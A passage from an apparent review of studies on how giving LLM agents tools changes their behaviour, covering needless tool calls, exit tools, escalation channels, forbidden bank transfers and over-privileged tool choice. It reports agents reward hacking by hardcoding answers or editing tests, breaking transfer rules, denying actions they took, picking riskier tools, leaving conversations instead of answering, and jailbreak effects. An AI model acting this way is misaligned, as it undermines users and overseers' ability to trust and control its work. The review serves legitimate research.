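The two exceptions are SimpleTIR-7B, whose training filtered out pointless steps, and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude result is hard to believe because it implies that the model solved only 36% of these simple problems without a tool, fewer than a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved. There is probably an error in the test or in the table.

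Zeng and colleagues also ran a version that was much less affected by chance. They had several models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate the true success rate closely, then tested them separately with tools. For Qwen3-8B, tools lowered the score on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without tools, and helped most on problems it solved between 20% and 40% of the time. This supports the original interpretation better than the results for the easy and hard groups do.

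Some of the figures should be treated with caution. Qwen3-8B makes about 0.6 calls per problem on the primary-school test in one table and 2.2 in another. GPT-5.2's score on a set of 54 much harder competition problems fell from 92% to 48% when it had the interpreter. Being able to run code shouldn't make a strong model that much worse at maths, so it would be worth checking for a fault, such as answers hitting a length limit.

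The results don't show how accuracy differed between runs with and without a call, so they can't separate the direct effects of calling the tool from the indirect effects of having it available. GPT-5.2 made about one call per ten problems and lost 3.8 points. Its calls could explain the entire loss, but so could a change in how it reasoned when it made no calls.

### What a needless call can cost

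Calling a tool can make an agent less accurate even when the tool works. In the calculator experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues made the agent begin with a call, so their results cover only the direct effect of calling. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% of the padded arithmetic problems by plain reasoning and 76.6% with a working calculator.

Qwen3-32B solved 669 problems with the working calculator but not with the dummy. These are weak evidence that the calculator was useful, because the model had solved 94% of them by plain reasoning, with no tool at all. The calculator mostly offset the loss in accuracy caused by having to call a tool. That loss was much smaller on a test that involves combining facts from several passages, between 0.6 and 2.5 points for the three models.

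An unneeded tool can do much more harm if it returns something false. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. On questions that a model had answered correctly without searching, it gave this wrong answer 56.4% of the time, averaged over 14 models. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without searching, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving the altered results.

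Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. After reading false search results, these models abandoned correct answers in 33% to 40% of cases, so a needless search can do harm as well as waste time. The experiment doesn't show how often newer models search needlessly, because it starts after the model has read the false results.

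### Which models call tools they do not need

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A quarter of the tasks were controls that need no tool, such as explaining a financial concept. The models had nine tools available in each field.

Llama 3.1 70B made needless tool calls on 77.73% of the control tasks, and the 8B version did so on 98.39%. The other 17 models each did so on at most 1.61%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size as the larger Llama, made none. Size therefore can't explain the gap, and Soni points to differences between model families and their training.

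The test doesn't isolate the effect of availability, because the system prompt describes when to call a tool and when not to. The finance version includes a warning that a needless call "wastes the user's time and produces a worse, more cluttered answer". The low rates for most models show that they can follow such guidance with nine tools available, but the Llama models called tools despite it.

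The 17 restrained models also answered at least 95% of the control tasks correctly. Soni didn't run the tasks without tools, but with scores that high, answer suppression can't have been common. The larger Llama made no tool call on about 22% of the controls, and it got three-fifths of those wrong. These may be suppressed answers, or the model may have written tool calls as ordinary text, which the software didn't run.

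Needless calls also depend heavily on the set-up. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a strict standard, under which a model doesn't need a tool for a question if it gets the answer right in ten runs out of ten without one. They gave four small open models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. Here is how often each model called the calculator:

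| Model | Calls when it didn't need the calculator | Calls when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 25% |

Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on nearly every control task in Soni's test, but in Cheng and colleagues' study it mostly did not use the calculator, even on problems where it needed help. The two studies differ in their questions, their tools and the software around the model. Cheng and colleagues wrote a separate handler to present tools in the format each model expects. Llama 3.1 therefore does not call tools in every setting, and a developer who changes the template may see quite different behaviour.

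Within a single study, the same model could overuse one tool and underuse another, so a general tendency to use tools can't explain both errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator too much and search too little, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small model trained mainly for Tamil. At one stage of development, the model called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that didn't need one. In one case, it searched Wikipedia in response to "hi".

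Models are more likely to call an irrelevant tool when the request happens to supply its inputs. The tide tool takes a port and a date, so a question about ferries from Whitby on Friday would fill both fields, although the tool has no ferry data. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) tests this by keeping the request the same and replacing, removing or adding fields in the tool's input. These changes strongly affected how often models called the irrelevant tool. Tests that use only tools whose inputs obviously don't fit may therefore underestimate how often models make needless calls.

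Zeng and colleagues report results from a test in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark. None of the available tools suits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. Leading models passed 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%. But a model can pass without helping the user, by explaining that its tools are unsuitable. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaved as it did on the memory questions, it would pass about 92% of the time while failing to answer most of the requests.

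### Longer toolsets

Real agents often have dozens of tools, most of them irrelevant to any one step. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 office tasks, such as moving a dentist appointment, and varied which of 100 tools the models were shown at each step.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number visible | Tasks completed | Wrong choices per task |
|---|---|---|---|
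| All of them | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| All whose inputs were available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next one on that route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The gap between 83% and 99% does not measure the harm done by 99 unneeded tools, because the test in the last row gave away the answer. The model had to choose a tool it could see, and the only one it saw was always the correct next step. The contents of the list matter more than its length. The short keyword lists did worse than the full list, presumably because they sometimes left out the tool that the task required.

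Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task with all 100 tools visible, but Nova 2 Pro completed 83%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, only 48%. The experiment can't detect answer suppression because the models had to pick a tool at each step.

Trimming the list still helped somewhat with a newer model. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed list of five tools with lists whose length depended on the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time from the fixed lists and 93.1% from the adjusted ones. The gap was wider, 60.9% against 76.8%, when the right tool was on the list but the search software hadn't ranked it first. Some of this gain is automatic, since a shorter list offers fewer wrong choices.

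Unneeded tools seem to be a particular problem when they resemble the right ones. *ToolMATH* (2026) reports that accuracy on maths problems falls as the number of steps grows, even when the right tools are available, and that it falls more steeply when closely similar tools are added. A wrong choice early in a long task can spoil everything that follows, so a confusion that does little harm on a single question may do much more over a day's work by an agent.

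*Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested agents on work closer to what they ordinarily do, and used more recent models than most of these studies. It gave GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro tasks that involved finding software faults, with access to system logs, a team's chat messages and its project plans. Removing the chat and planning tools made no significant difference to accuracy, while removing the logs noticeably lowered it. Each model had only 25 runs with each set of tools, so two scores would have to differ by roughly 20 to 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A loss as large as Flash-Lite's would have been obvious, but a loss of a few points, like those of most leading models on the maths problems, would not.

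## Tools for leaving a conversation or reporting a problem

Developers can give a model an exit tool, which lets it leave a conversation, or an escalation channel, which lets it report a problem to a person. Studies of both show how often models use these tools when they don't have to, although the text around the tools usually encourages or discourages their use.

### Offering an exit and asking about one

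In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation, though none actually ended it. The first was a tool, which they call a bail tool. For the second, they stated in the system prompt that the model could write the string SWITCHCONVERSATION at any time. For the third, the software inserted a question after each of the model's replies about whether it would rather continue or switch to a new conversation, then removed the question and the model's answer.

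To measure how often models would leave real conversations, the researchers used logs of people talking to ChatGPT and similar systems from two collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4 32B) wrote their own replies to each user message. They chose to leave between 0.28% and 32% of conversations at some point, depending on the model, the collection and the method.

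These figures are probably too high because the logs contain another model's replies, which seem to make models more likely to leave. In a separate test, putting a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 into the conversation raised exit rates by up to a factor of four. Ensign and colleagues can't explain this. GPT-4 often gave the same curt refusal, and other models frequently left after it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were varied and had a similar effect.

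The other reason applies only to the direct question, which models sometimes misunderstood. A model might treat the question as the next text to translate if the user had been asking for translations, or mistake it for a document the user had forgotten to paste in. Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to choose to leave, 1,852 (22%) were mistakes of this kind. Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only three of these mistakes, or 166 when it could reason first.

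After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate real exit rates of 0.06% to 7%. This estimate is cautious because it corrects for a fourfold inflation, the largest they found, which won't apply to every model.

How often models left depended on whether they were offered an exit or asked about leaving, and the prompts that made a given model leave also varied substantially between the three methods. One likely reason is that a model can ignore a tool and carry on, but it has to choose when asked a question. The order of the choices also affects its answer. Hermes 3 3B, a small open model, answered the question after 59 neutral messages. It chose to leave 59% of the time when the question mentioned leaving first, and 11% when it mentioned continuing first.

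Unlike the tool's description, the question also suggested reasons for leaving, such as feeling "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable". Ensign and colleagues suspected that the position of the text also mattered, so they moved the question into the system prompt, where the tool and the string already were. The resulting pattern of exits matched none of the other three, and they consider the matter unresolved.

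### Permission to leave, in different words

According to the exit tool's description, the model "may call this tool if" it would prefer to switch to a new interaction and have its context cleared, and doing so will help the researchers understand its preferences. The word "may" leaves the choice to the model, but the description is slightly more prescriptive than a neutral one such as "Ends this conversation" because it includes a condition and a reason for calling the tool.

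The description also says that calling the tool won't affect the current conversation. This was true, but it meant that choosing to leave had no consequences. Qwen3-8B's reasoning reflected this, describing the tool as "just a check". Qwen2.5-7B's responses did not always account for it. In one case, the model called the tool 13 times, treated the calls as failed attempts, and wrote the story the user had asked for.

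Ensign and colleagues rewrote the description in several ways. They removed the sentence about having no effect, removed the reason for offering the tool, or added feeling upset or disrespected as grounds for leaving. In other versions, they replaced switching conversations with ending the chat, disconnecting from the user, or terminating "this instance" of the model. They tested each of these three with both the original tool name, `switchconversation_tool`, and a matching name such as `terminate_tool`, which separates the effect of the name from that of the description.

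Rewording tended to change how often models left, but not the kinds of request that made them leave. The researchers had avoided the phrase "end the conversation" in case it discouraged models from using the tool, but the results for "end this chat" were mixed, and some models left more often. An exit rate therefore depends on the wording as well as the model.

### Leaving without refusing

Ensign and colleagues estimate that in up to 13% of the real conversations, models left when they would not have refused the request without an exit tool. In those cases, leaving did not just replace a refusal, and the user might have lost a reply that the model would otherwise have given.

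They tested many more models on BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages based on situations in which models had left conversations. Most are harmful requests, but some are just unpleasant or odd, such as a request to role-play finding a six-month-old tuna sandwich in a lunchbox. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Most models left without refusing the request in less than 2% of cases.

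A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, which leaves no reply to check for a refusal, so the researchers had to estimate how often models leave without refusing. They ran each prompt without an exit tool, found how often the model didn't refuse, and multiplied this by how often it left when it could. This treats leaving and refusing as independent, which they may not be. If a model refuses a request half the time and leaves half the time, the formula gives 25%, even if the model leaves only when it would have refused and the correct figure is 0%. The error is small when a model nearly always reacts to a prompt in the same way.

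With some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0 to 2% normally. Part of this rise comes from the calculation, because fewer refusals make the multiplied estimate larger, but jailbreaks also tended to raise the exit rate itself. In versions of Qwen3-8B that other developers had altered to suppress refusals, exits without refusals rose from 3% to as much as 31%, though only with some exit methods. Two of the three altered versions left less often than the original when asked the direct question.

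Models can also refuse without leaving. The clearest examples involved immediate danger to other people, such as a user who wanted help covering up a bomb in a crowded building. Ensign and colleagues think this happens because a model that stays may be able to talk the user out of it.

### Claude's tool for ending conversations

Some companies have built chatbots that can end a conversation. Users complained that one of these, Microsoft's Bing Chat, did so too often. According to a copy of its prompt that one user posted, it "must" end the conversation when there was tension with the user, so it was following an instruction.

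Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a similar ability in its consumer apps in August 2025, but with instructions that discourage its use. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), presents the ability mainly as an easy precaution in case the models have welfare that matters morally. In pre-release tests with simulated users, Opus 4 had tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

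The tool's description stated only that it closes the conversation and prevents further messages. Additional instructions restricted its use. Claude may end a chat when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation. It must not do so when users may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues describe also required Claude to give a warning first. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

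Although the tool's description is neutral, this case doesn't show the effect of availability alone. If Claude seldom ends a conversation, it may be following its instructions.

The ability to end a conversation still existed in late 2026, though Anthropic had moved or changed some of the text about it. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compared the published prompts for two newer models. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 let Claude end a conversation when mistreated, after a single warning, but the prompt for Fable 5.1 didn't mention the tool. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described rules much like those of 2025 and attributed them to an unpublished part of its prompt. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because a tool's instructions often accompany its definition.

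Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced in October and in effect from 12 November, also made abuse of the company's models a breach of its rules. The ban covers sustained, needless cruelty but not ordinary frustration or testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the ban is enforced mainly by ending the conversation. Claude can end conversations in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as well as in the chat app, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

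### A channel for reporting faulty tests

An agent given an impossible task may need a way to report the problem rather than a way to leave. Gomez (2026) studied this in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, using nine programming problems with tests that either rejected correct solutions or contained wrong data. Agents often respond to such tests by reward hacking, or getting a passing result without properly solving the problem. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent wrote expected answers into its code or edited the test files.

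One problem can be solved with any pair of numbers that meets a certain condition, but the test accepted only the pairs its authors had chosen. One of these pairs contained 20250126, the date of the contest. In one run, Claude Fable 5 worked out a correct general solution, recognised the date, and reported that no method could reproduce the expected output.

Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, giving 360 runs per condition. The channel was a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer. The policy document banned editing the tests or writing in the answers.

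| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither channel nor policy | 23.6% | |
| Channel | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |
| Brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% | |

The agents didn't seem to use reporting as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of the problems with neither addition and 53.6% with the channel alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

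The channel's description strongly encourages its use, calling reporting "a normal and expected part of responsible operation" and always preferable to a manipulated solution. The system prompt makes the same points. Gomez acknowledges that this mixes the availability of the tool with advice to use it, and that a neutral description would help separate the two.

In the last row of the table, a brief instruction not to cheat, with no tool, reduced cheating to 61 runs. The channel and its accompanying text reduced it from 85 runs to 54, but the seven-run difference between the two results could easily be chance. The reduction with the channel might therefore come largely from telling agents that cheating is wrong, and the study can't show how much the tool itself contributed.

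Two choices in how Gomez counted cheating also affect the size of the fall. Gomez dropped six models that had cheated in fewer than 8% of their baseline runs, and did not rerun the baseline for the others. This makes every later condition look slightly better, because some models will have passed the threshold partly by luck. Gomez also counted editing a faulty test as cheating even when the model submitted a correct solution, though many programmers would call that edit a repair. Without those cases, the channel reduced cheating from 55 runs to 38.

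In an earlier study (2025), Gomez tested an escalation channel on ten models in a scenario where agents could use blackmail. The rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73% to 1.21%, a much larger effect than the channel had on cheating in the coding tasks.

### Whether reports replaced cheating

Of the 154 fault reports, 152 (98.7%) came from runs in which the agent did not cheat. The other two both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem. Gomez takes the small overlap between reporting and cheating as evidence of "genuine redirection", meaning that the channel led agents to report when they would otherwise have cheated.

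Most runs had no cheating, so a high percentage of reports from runs without cheating is partly to be expected. If each model's reports had fallen at random among its runs, about 89% would have involved no cheating. When agents had both the channel and the policy, 71 of the 95 reports came from six models that never cheated in that condition. Even so, agents that reported were less likely to cheat. Only two runs had both a report and cheating, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

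But this doesn't show what those agents would have done without the channel. For example, 24 of 100 agents might cheat when there is no channel, while 76 behave honestly. After a channel is added, 16 of the honest agents might file reports while the same 24 still cheat. No agent would both report and cheat, but the channel would not have prevented any cheating. In the real study, the separation between reporting and cheating may also be partly due to the instructions, which told agents to report instead of submitting a manipulated solution. After a report, the software also told the agent that no further attempts were needed, which removed much of the reason to cheat.

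Comparing the runs with and without the channel is more informative. Each model had 45 runs in each condition:

| Model | Cheating without channel | Cheating with channel | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 19 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
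| Kimi K2.7 Code | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All eight | 85 | 54 | 59 |

Cheating never fell by more than the number of reports, as we would expect if reports replaced cheating. Grok 4.5 is the most suggestive case, since it cheated in 12 fewer runs and made 15 reports. But there were 59 reports in total and only 31 fewer runs with cheating, so at least about half of the reports probably came from agents that would have behaved honestly anyway. These reports can still be useful to a developer, since 153 of the 154 across both conditions correctly identified the fault.

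### Knowing about a fault without reporting it

Gomez concludes that "availability is not use". Agents could always have mentioned a faulty test in the work they submitted, but they raised a concern about the tests there in only 11.8% of all runs, compared with 44.3% in their visible reasoning or code comments. Even with a dedicated channel for reports, they filed one in 16.4% of runs, and in 26.4% when they also had the policy.

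The low rates are partly due to agents that never noticed the fault. But in the two conditions with a channel, the agent correctly identified the fault in its reasoning or its report in 348 runs, and it filed a correct report in only 153 of these (44%), even though the prompt recommended using the channel.

This supports the simpler conclusion that developers can't assume agents will use a channel just because it exists. Gomez also makes the stronger claim that "design, not availability" determines use, but the study can't establish this because no condition described the channel neutrally. The rise to 26.4% also doesn't come purely from adding a policy, because the prompt in that condition also told agents that they "must escalate" if the task conflicted with the policy.

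### An exit that nobody uses

A tool that a model rarely uses can still have a substantial effect, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's suppressed answers showed. An exit tool could likewise change conversations that the model never leaves. Neither Ensign and colleagues nor Gomez tested whether it does.

Ensign and colleagues list this as an open question and describe several possible effects. A model with an exit tool might think it is supposed to leave, and so steer the conversation towards a natural end. It might also expect an unpleasant exchange and trust the user less. They had already measured how often models refused when there was no exit. As a simple check, they could have compared this with refusals in conversations where the model had the tool but didn't call it, although exits would remove some conversations from the sample.

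Researchers tried to control for the presence of a tool by giving Qwen2.5-7B one that only generated a random word. In its reasoning about one unwelcome request, the model wrote that calling the tool would let it "sidestep the issue" without answering. A model can apparently use even a pointless tool to avoid a request, which makes it hard to find a tool that is truly irrelevant.

In the coding study, agents that had the reporting channel but filed no report cheated in 52 of 301 runs (17%), compared with 24% of runs without the channel. Having the channel might have indirectly made these agents less likely to cheat. It might equally be that some agents that would have cheated filed reports instead, and so were not counted in this group. The total fall in cheating is compatible with either explanation.

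Gomez also had nine problems with correct tests, where agents would have had little reason to report anything. Running these problems with the reporting channel could have shown whether an unused channel affects agents, for example by making them more cautious or leading them to finish fewer solutions. Gomez ran them only without the channel, to confirm that agents rarely cheat when the tests are correct.

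## Tools that make a forbidden or riskier action possible

An agent can make a forbidden payment only if it has a payment tool, so giving it one may lead to violations even if the agent is no more inclined to break rules than before. It is harder to tell whether having the tool also increases that inclination. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests with simulated dangerous tools, similarly distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do if it had a dangerous capability.

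### A transfer limit with and without a transfer tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, to move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Each model received the same requests under three setups. In the first, it had no tools and could only reply in text. In the other two, it had tools for making transfers and writing log files, and the software let forbidden transfers through in one setup and blocked them in the other.

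Some requests were plain. Others called the transfer an internal adjustment, required arithmetic first, claimed administrative authority or described an emergency. With 50 requests of each type, this came to 1,500 runs. Here is how often each model broke the rules, counting its advice when it had no tools and its attempted or completed transfers when it did:

| Type of request | Llama, words only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, words only | Mistral, with tools |
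|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in text. Llama did, but Mistral's replies broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, which Yu and colleagues mostly attribute to Mistral misreading the rules. In emergencies, Mistral broke the rules as often in text as in its actions, and it never broke them on plain requests, even when it had the tools. The contrast between text and actions was therefore largest for Llama. Llama also broke the rules more often on plain requests than when the user claimed authority or described an emergency, so pressure from the user doesn't explain its behaviour.

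### Testing the causal claim

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is "a primary driver of safety misalignment". Their argument is roughly this:

1. The versions with and without tools are otherwise identical.
2. Without tools, the models keep to the transfer limit.
3. With tools, they often break it.
4. Therefore, having tools makes the models less compliant.

"Keep to the limit" means something different with tools than without them. Without tools, a model could break the limit only in words, but with tools the researchers counted what it did. A person without a car never speeds, so if they start speeding after getting one, that doesn't show whether their attitude to speed limits changed. Likewise, a model that had always been willing to send $2,000 would produce the same results as one that became willing when it saw the tool.

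The tool causes violations in the sense that no money can move without it, and a bank should care about this direct effect. The study also gives good evidence that Llama's statements are a poor guide to its actions. In a printed example, the model without tools refuses a $2,000 transfer and correctly cites the limit, so ignorance of the rule can't easily explain the forbidden transfers.

It is also doubtful that the versions were otherwise identical. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so an agent's first action should be the same whether or not the software will block it. But in the printed example, the agent splits the payment in one version and tries to send the full amount in the other. Either something else in the input differed, or the output varied despite the setting.

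The reported gap between attempted and completed violations may not reflect the agents' behaviour. Llama attempted a violation in 82% of requests that needed arithmetic and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that blocking hides about half of the violations an agent attempts. But they say they measured completed violations in the version that blocks nothing, where every attempt should succeed.

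The gap between 82% and 41% could come entirely from the researchers' decision to block violations in half of the runs. Each request ran once in each version with tools, making 100 runs per type. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each version, then 82 of the 100 runs contain an attempt and 41 contain a completed violation. In that case, 41% would not be a finding about agents, but the researchers' general point would still hold, because a log of completed transfers misses the blocked ones.

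A fairer comparison would let the model break the rule by acting in both conditions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) comes closer to this, testing four newer open models on 156 cases in a simulated bank. In one condition, the software looked up the relevant facts, the model wrote a single list of actions, and the software carried them out. In another, the model called the tools itself, one at a time. Neither condition blocked forbidden actions.

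The models handled 90.5% of cases correctly when they wrote a list and 88.8% when they called tools. This difference could well be chance, and it is far smaller than a jump from 0% to 85%. The rules and models differ from those in the transfer study, and both conditions gave the model a way to act, so Huyut didn't test the effect of adding a tool to a model that had none. But the result is evidence against the idea that calling tools in itself makes models much more likely to break rules.

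### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared what models said with what they did in the same run. They gave six models simulated tools for reaching records in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, then asked for data the models weren't supposed to access. Five of the seven requests in each field used a jailbreak. They counted a run as a gap if the model tried to make a forbidden tool call but then refused the request in its final message and included no private data there.

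| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal and forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal and forbidden call, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 21% | 27% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 4% | 62% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 8% | 36% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 7% | 40% | 4% |

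Even with a prompt that warned them to check whether each action was authorised, models both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. Under a third prompt, which urged models to use tools, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79%). The figure for Claude was 7%.

Every run had tools, so the study can't show how adding them changes what models do. The prompt that the researchers call neutral also told models to use the available tools to help with the request, so it didn't test the effect of availability alone.

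An agent that refuses after making a forbidden call may have changed course because of what the call returned. The researchers scored the message that the model wrote after its last call, so an agent that fetched a record, saw that it was private and declined to pass it on would count as having a gap between what it said and what it did. Of the 219 cases, 167 involved only one forbidden call, which is compatible with this explanation. The query would still be a breach in a real hospital.

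Huyut found something similar in the simulated bank. In 26% of the 287 runs with a violation, the agent sent a message denying the action it had taken. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the cancellation deadline, the customer asked for an exception, and the agent replied that it couldn't cancel the loan because the deadline had passed. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed that the agent had refused, which may have prompted the denial.

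These denials were most common, at 41% of violations, when the model wrote its list of actions and its message in one reply. In several cases it corrected its own date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the wrong action. Some mismatches between what the model says and what it does may therefore arise because it commits to an action before it finishes working out whether the action is allowed.

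Cartagena and Teixeira warn that Claude's low rate of forbidden calls comes more from avoiding tools than from better judgement, because it made no tool call in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. When they did call a tool, all six models made a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time. But the requests were for forbidden data, and in most fields any call to a tool that reads data broke the rules, so not calling it was the right response. Measuring how often Claude calls tools on legitimate requests would be a better test of whether it was being careful or merely passive.

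The study also found that blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them. The design could hardly have produced any other result, because a model learned about the blocking only when the software blocked one of its calls, and by then the run already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. To find out whether blocking deters agents, researchers would have to count later attempts or tell the agent about the block in advance.

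### Choosing more power than the task needs

An agent can take unnecessary risks without breaking any stated rule. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents choose an over-privileged tool, one with more power or access than the task requires. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three tools with ordinary privileges and three with greater ones, and any one of the six can do the job alone.

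In one scenario, the user wants to change who an employee reports to. The three ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its usual checks and records. The stronger tools write directly to the database, skip the personnel department's processing or change every company directory at once. An agent has up to five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

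The table gives the overall rate for each model, worked out from the results for five types of risk, and the rates for two of those types:

| Model | All scenarios | Stronger tool skips a safety check | Stronger tool affects more people or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 74% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | 41% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | 49% | 17% |
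| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% | 46% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32% | 29% | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The models were least likely to choose a stronger tool when it affected more people or systems than the task involved. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred most often when the stronger tool made a lasting change but a temporary change would have been enough.

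Many of these choices came after an ordinary tool had failed. The first call to each ordinary tool always returned a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, while the stronger tools worked immediately. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. The share of remaining runs in which it chose a stronger tool rose even more steeply than these counts, because fewer runs were still going at each stage.

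The default prompt may have contributed to agents switching to stronger tools, because it allowed them to "retry or try alternative tools" when a tool failed. The stronger tools were among the alternatives, and the prompt did not forbid using them. An agent that switched was therefore not disobeying an instruction, though its choice was poor by the standards of computer security.

In another respect, the benchmark underestimates the problem. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), who reran it in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, point out that every ordinary tool works on the second call. An agent that tries all three once and then uses a stronger one isn't counted as using it prematurely, though it only had to retry an ordinary tool. For one of their eight models, only 18.8% of runs under the default prompt finished the task without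 a stronger tool, though the rest include runs that didn't finish at all. They also found that labelling tools with their privilege cut premature use by up to 19.3 points.

Agents also turn to stronger options that a written rule forbids. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Many tasks included an emergency option, but the situation didn't meet the written conditions for using it. In 52 of a sample of 178 runs with a violation, the agent took such an option after the normal one failed, which was the most common route. When the rule came from an internal document, the agent usually wrote it down before breaking it.

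All the agents in that sample had instructions to keep going until the task was done, so their behaviour isn't a response to the emergency option's availability alone. Lee and colleagues also didn't run the tasks without that option. Without it, some agents might have stopped, and others might have found another way to break the rule.

### A more convenient way to make a prohibited edit

A small experiment in *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the main flaw of the transfer study because the agent could break the rule in both conditions. Zhang gave agents seven software repair tasks, each with a real fault and a test that no correct repair could pass, and told them not to edit the tests.

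With the restricted tools, an agent could read and search files, run the tests, and change a file by writing out a formal list of edits. With the open tools, it had a text editor and could run any command, which made editing a test much easier. In some runs, the agent received a false message that a person in charge had given permission to edit the test. It was supposed to ignore the message because its standing instructions hadn't changed.

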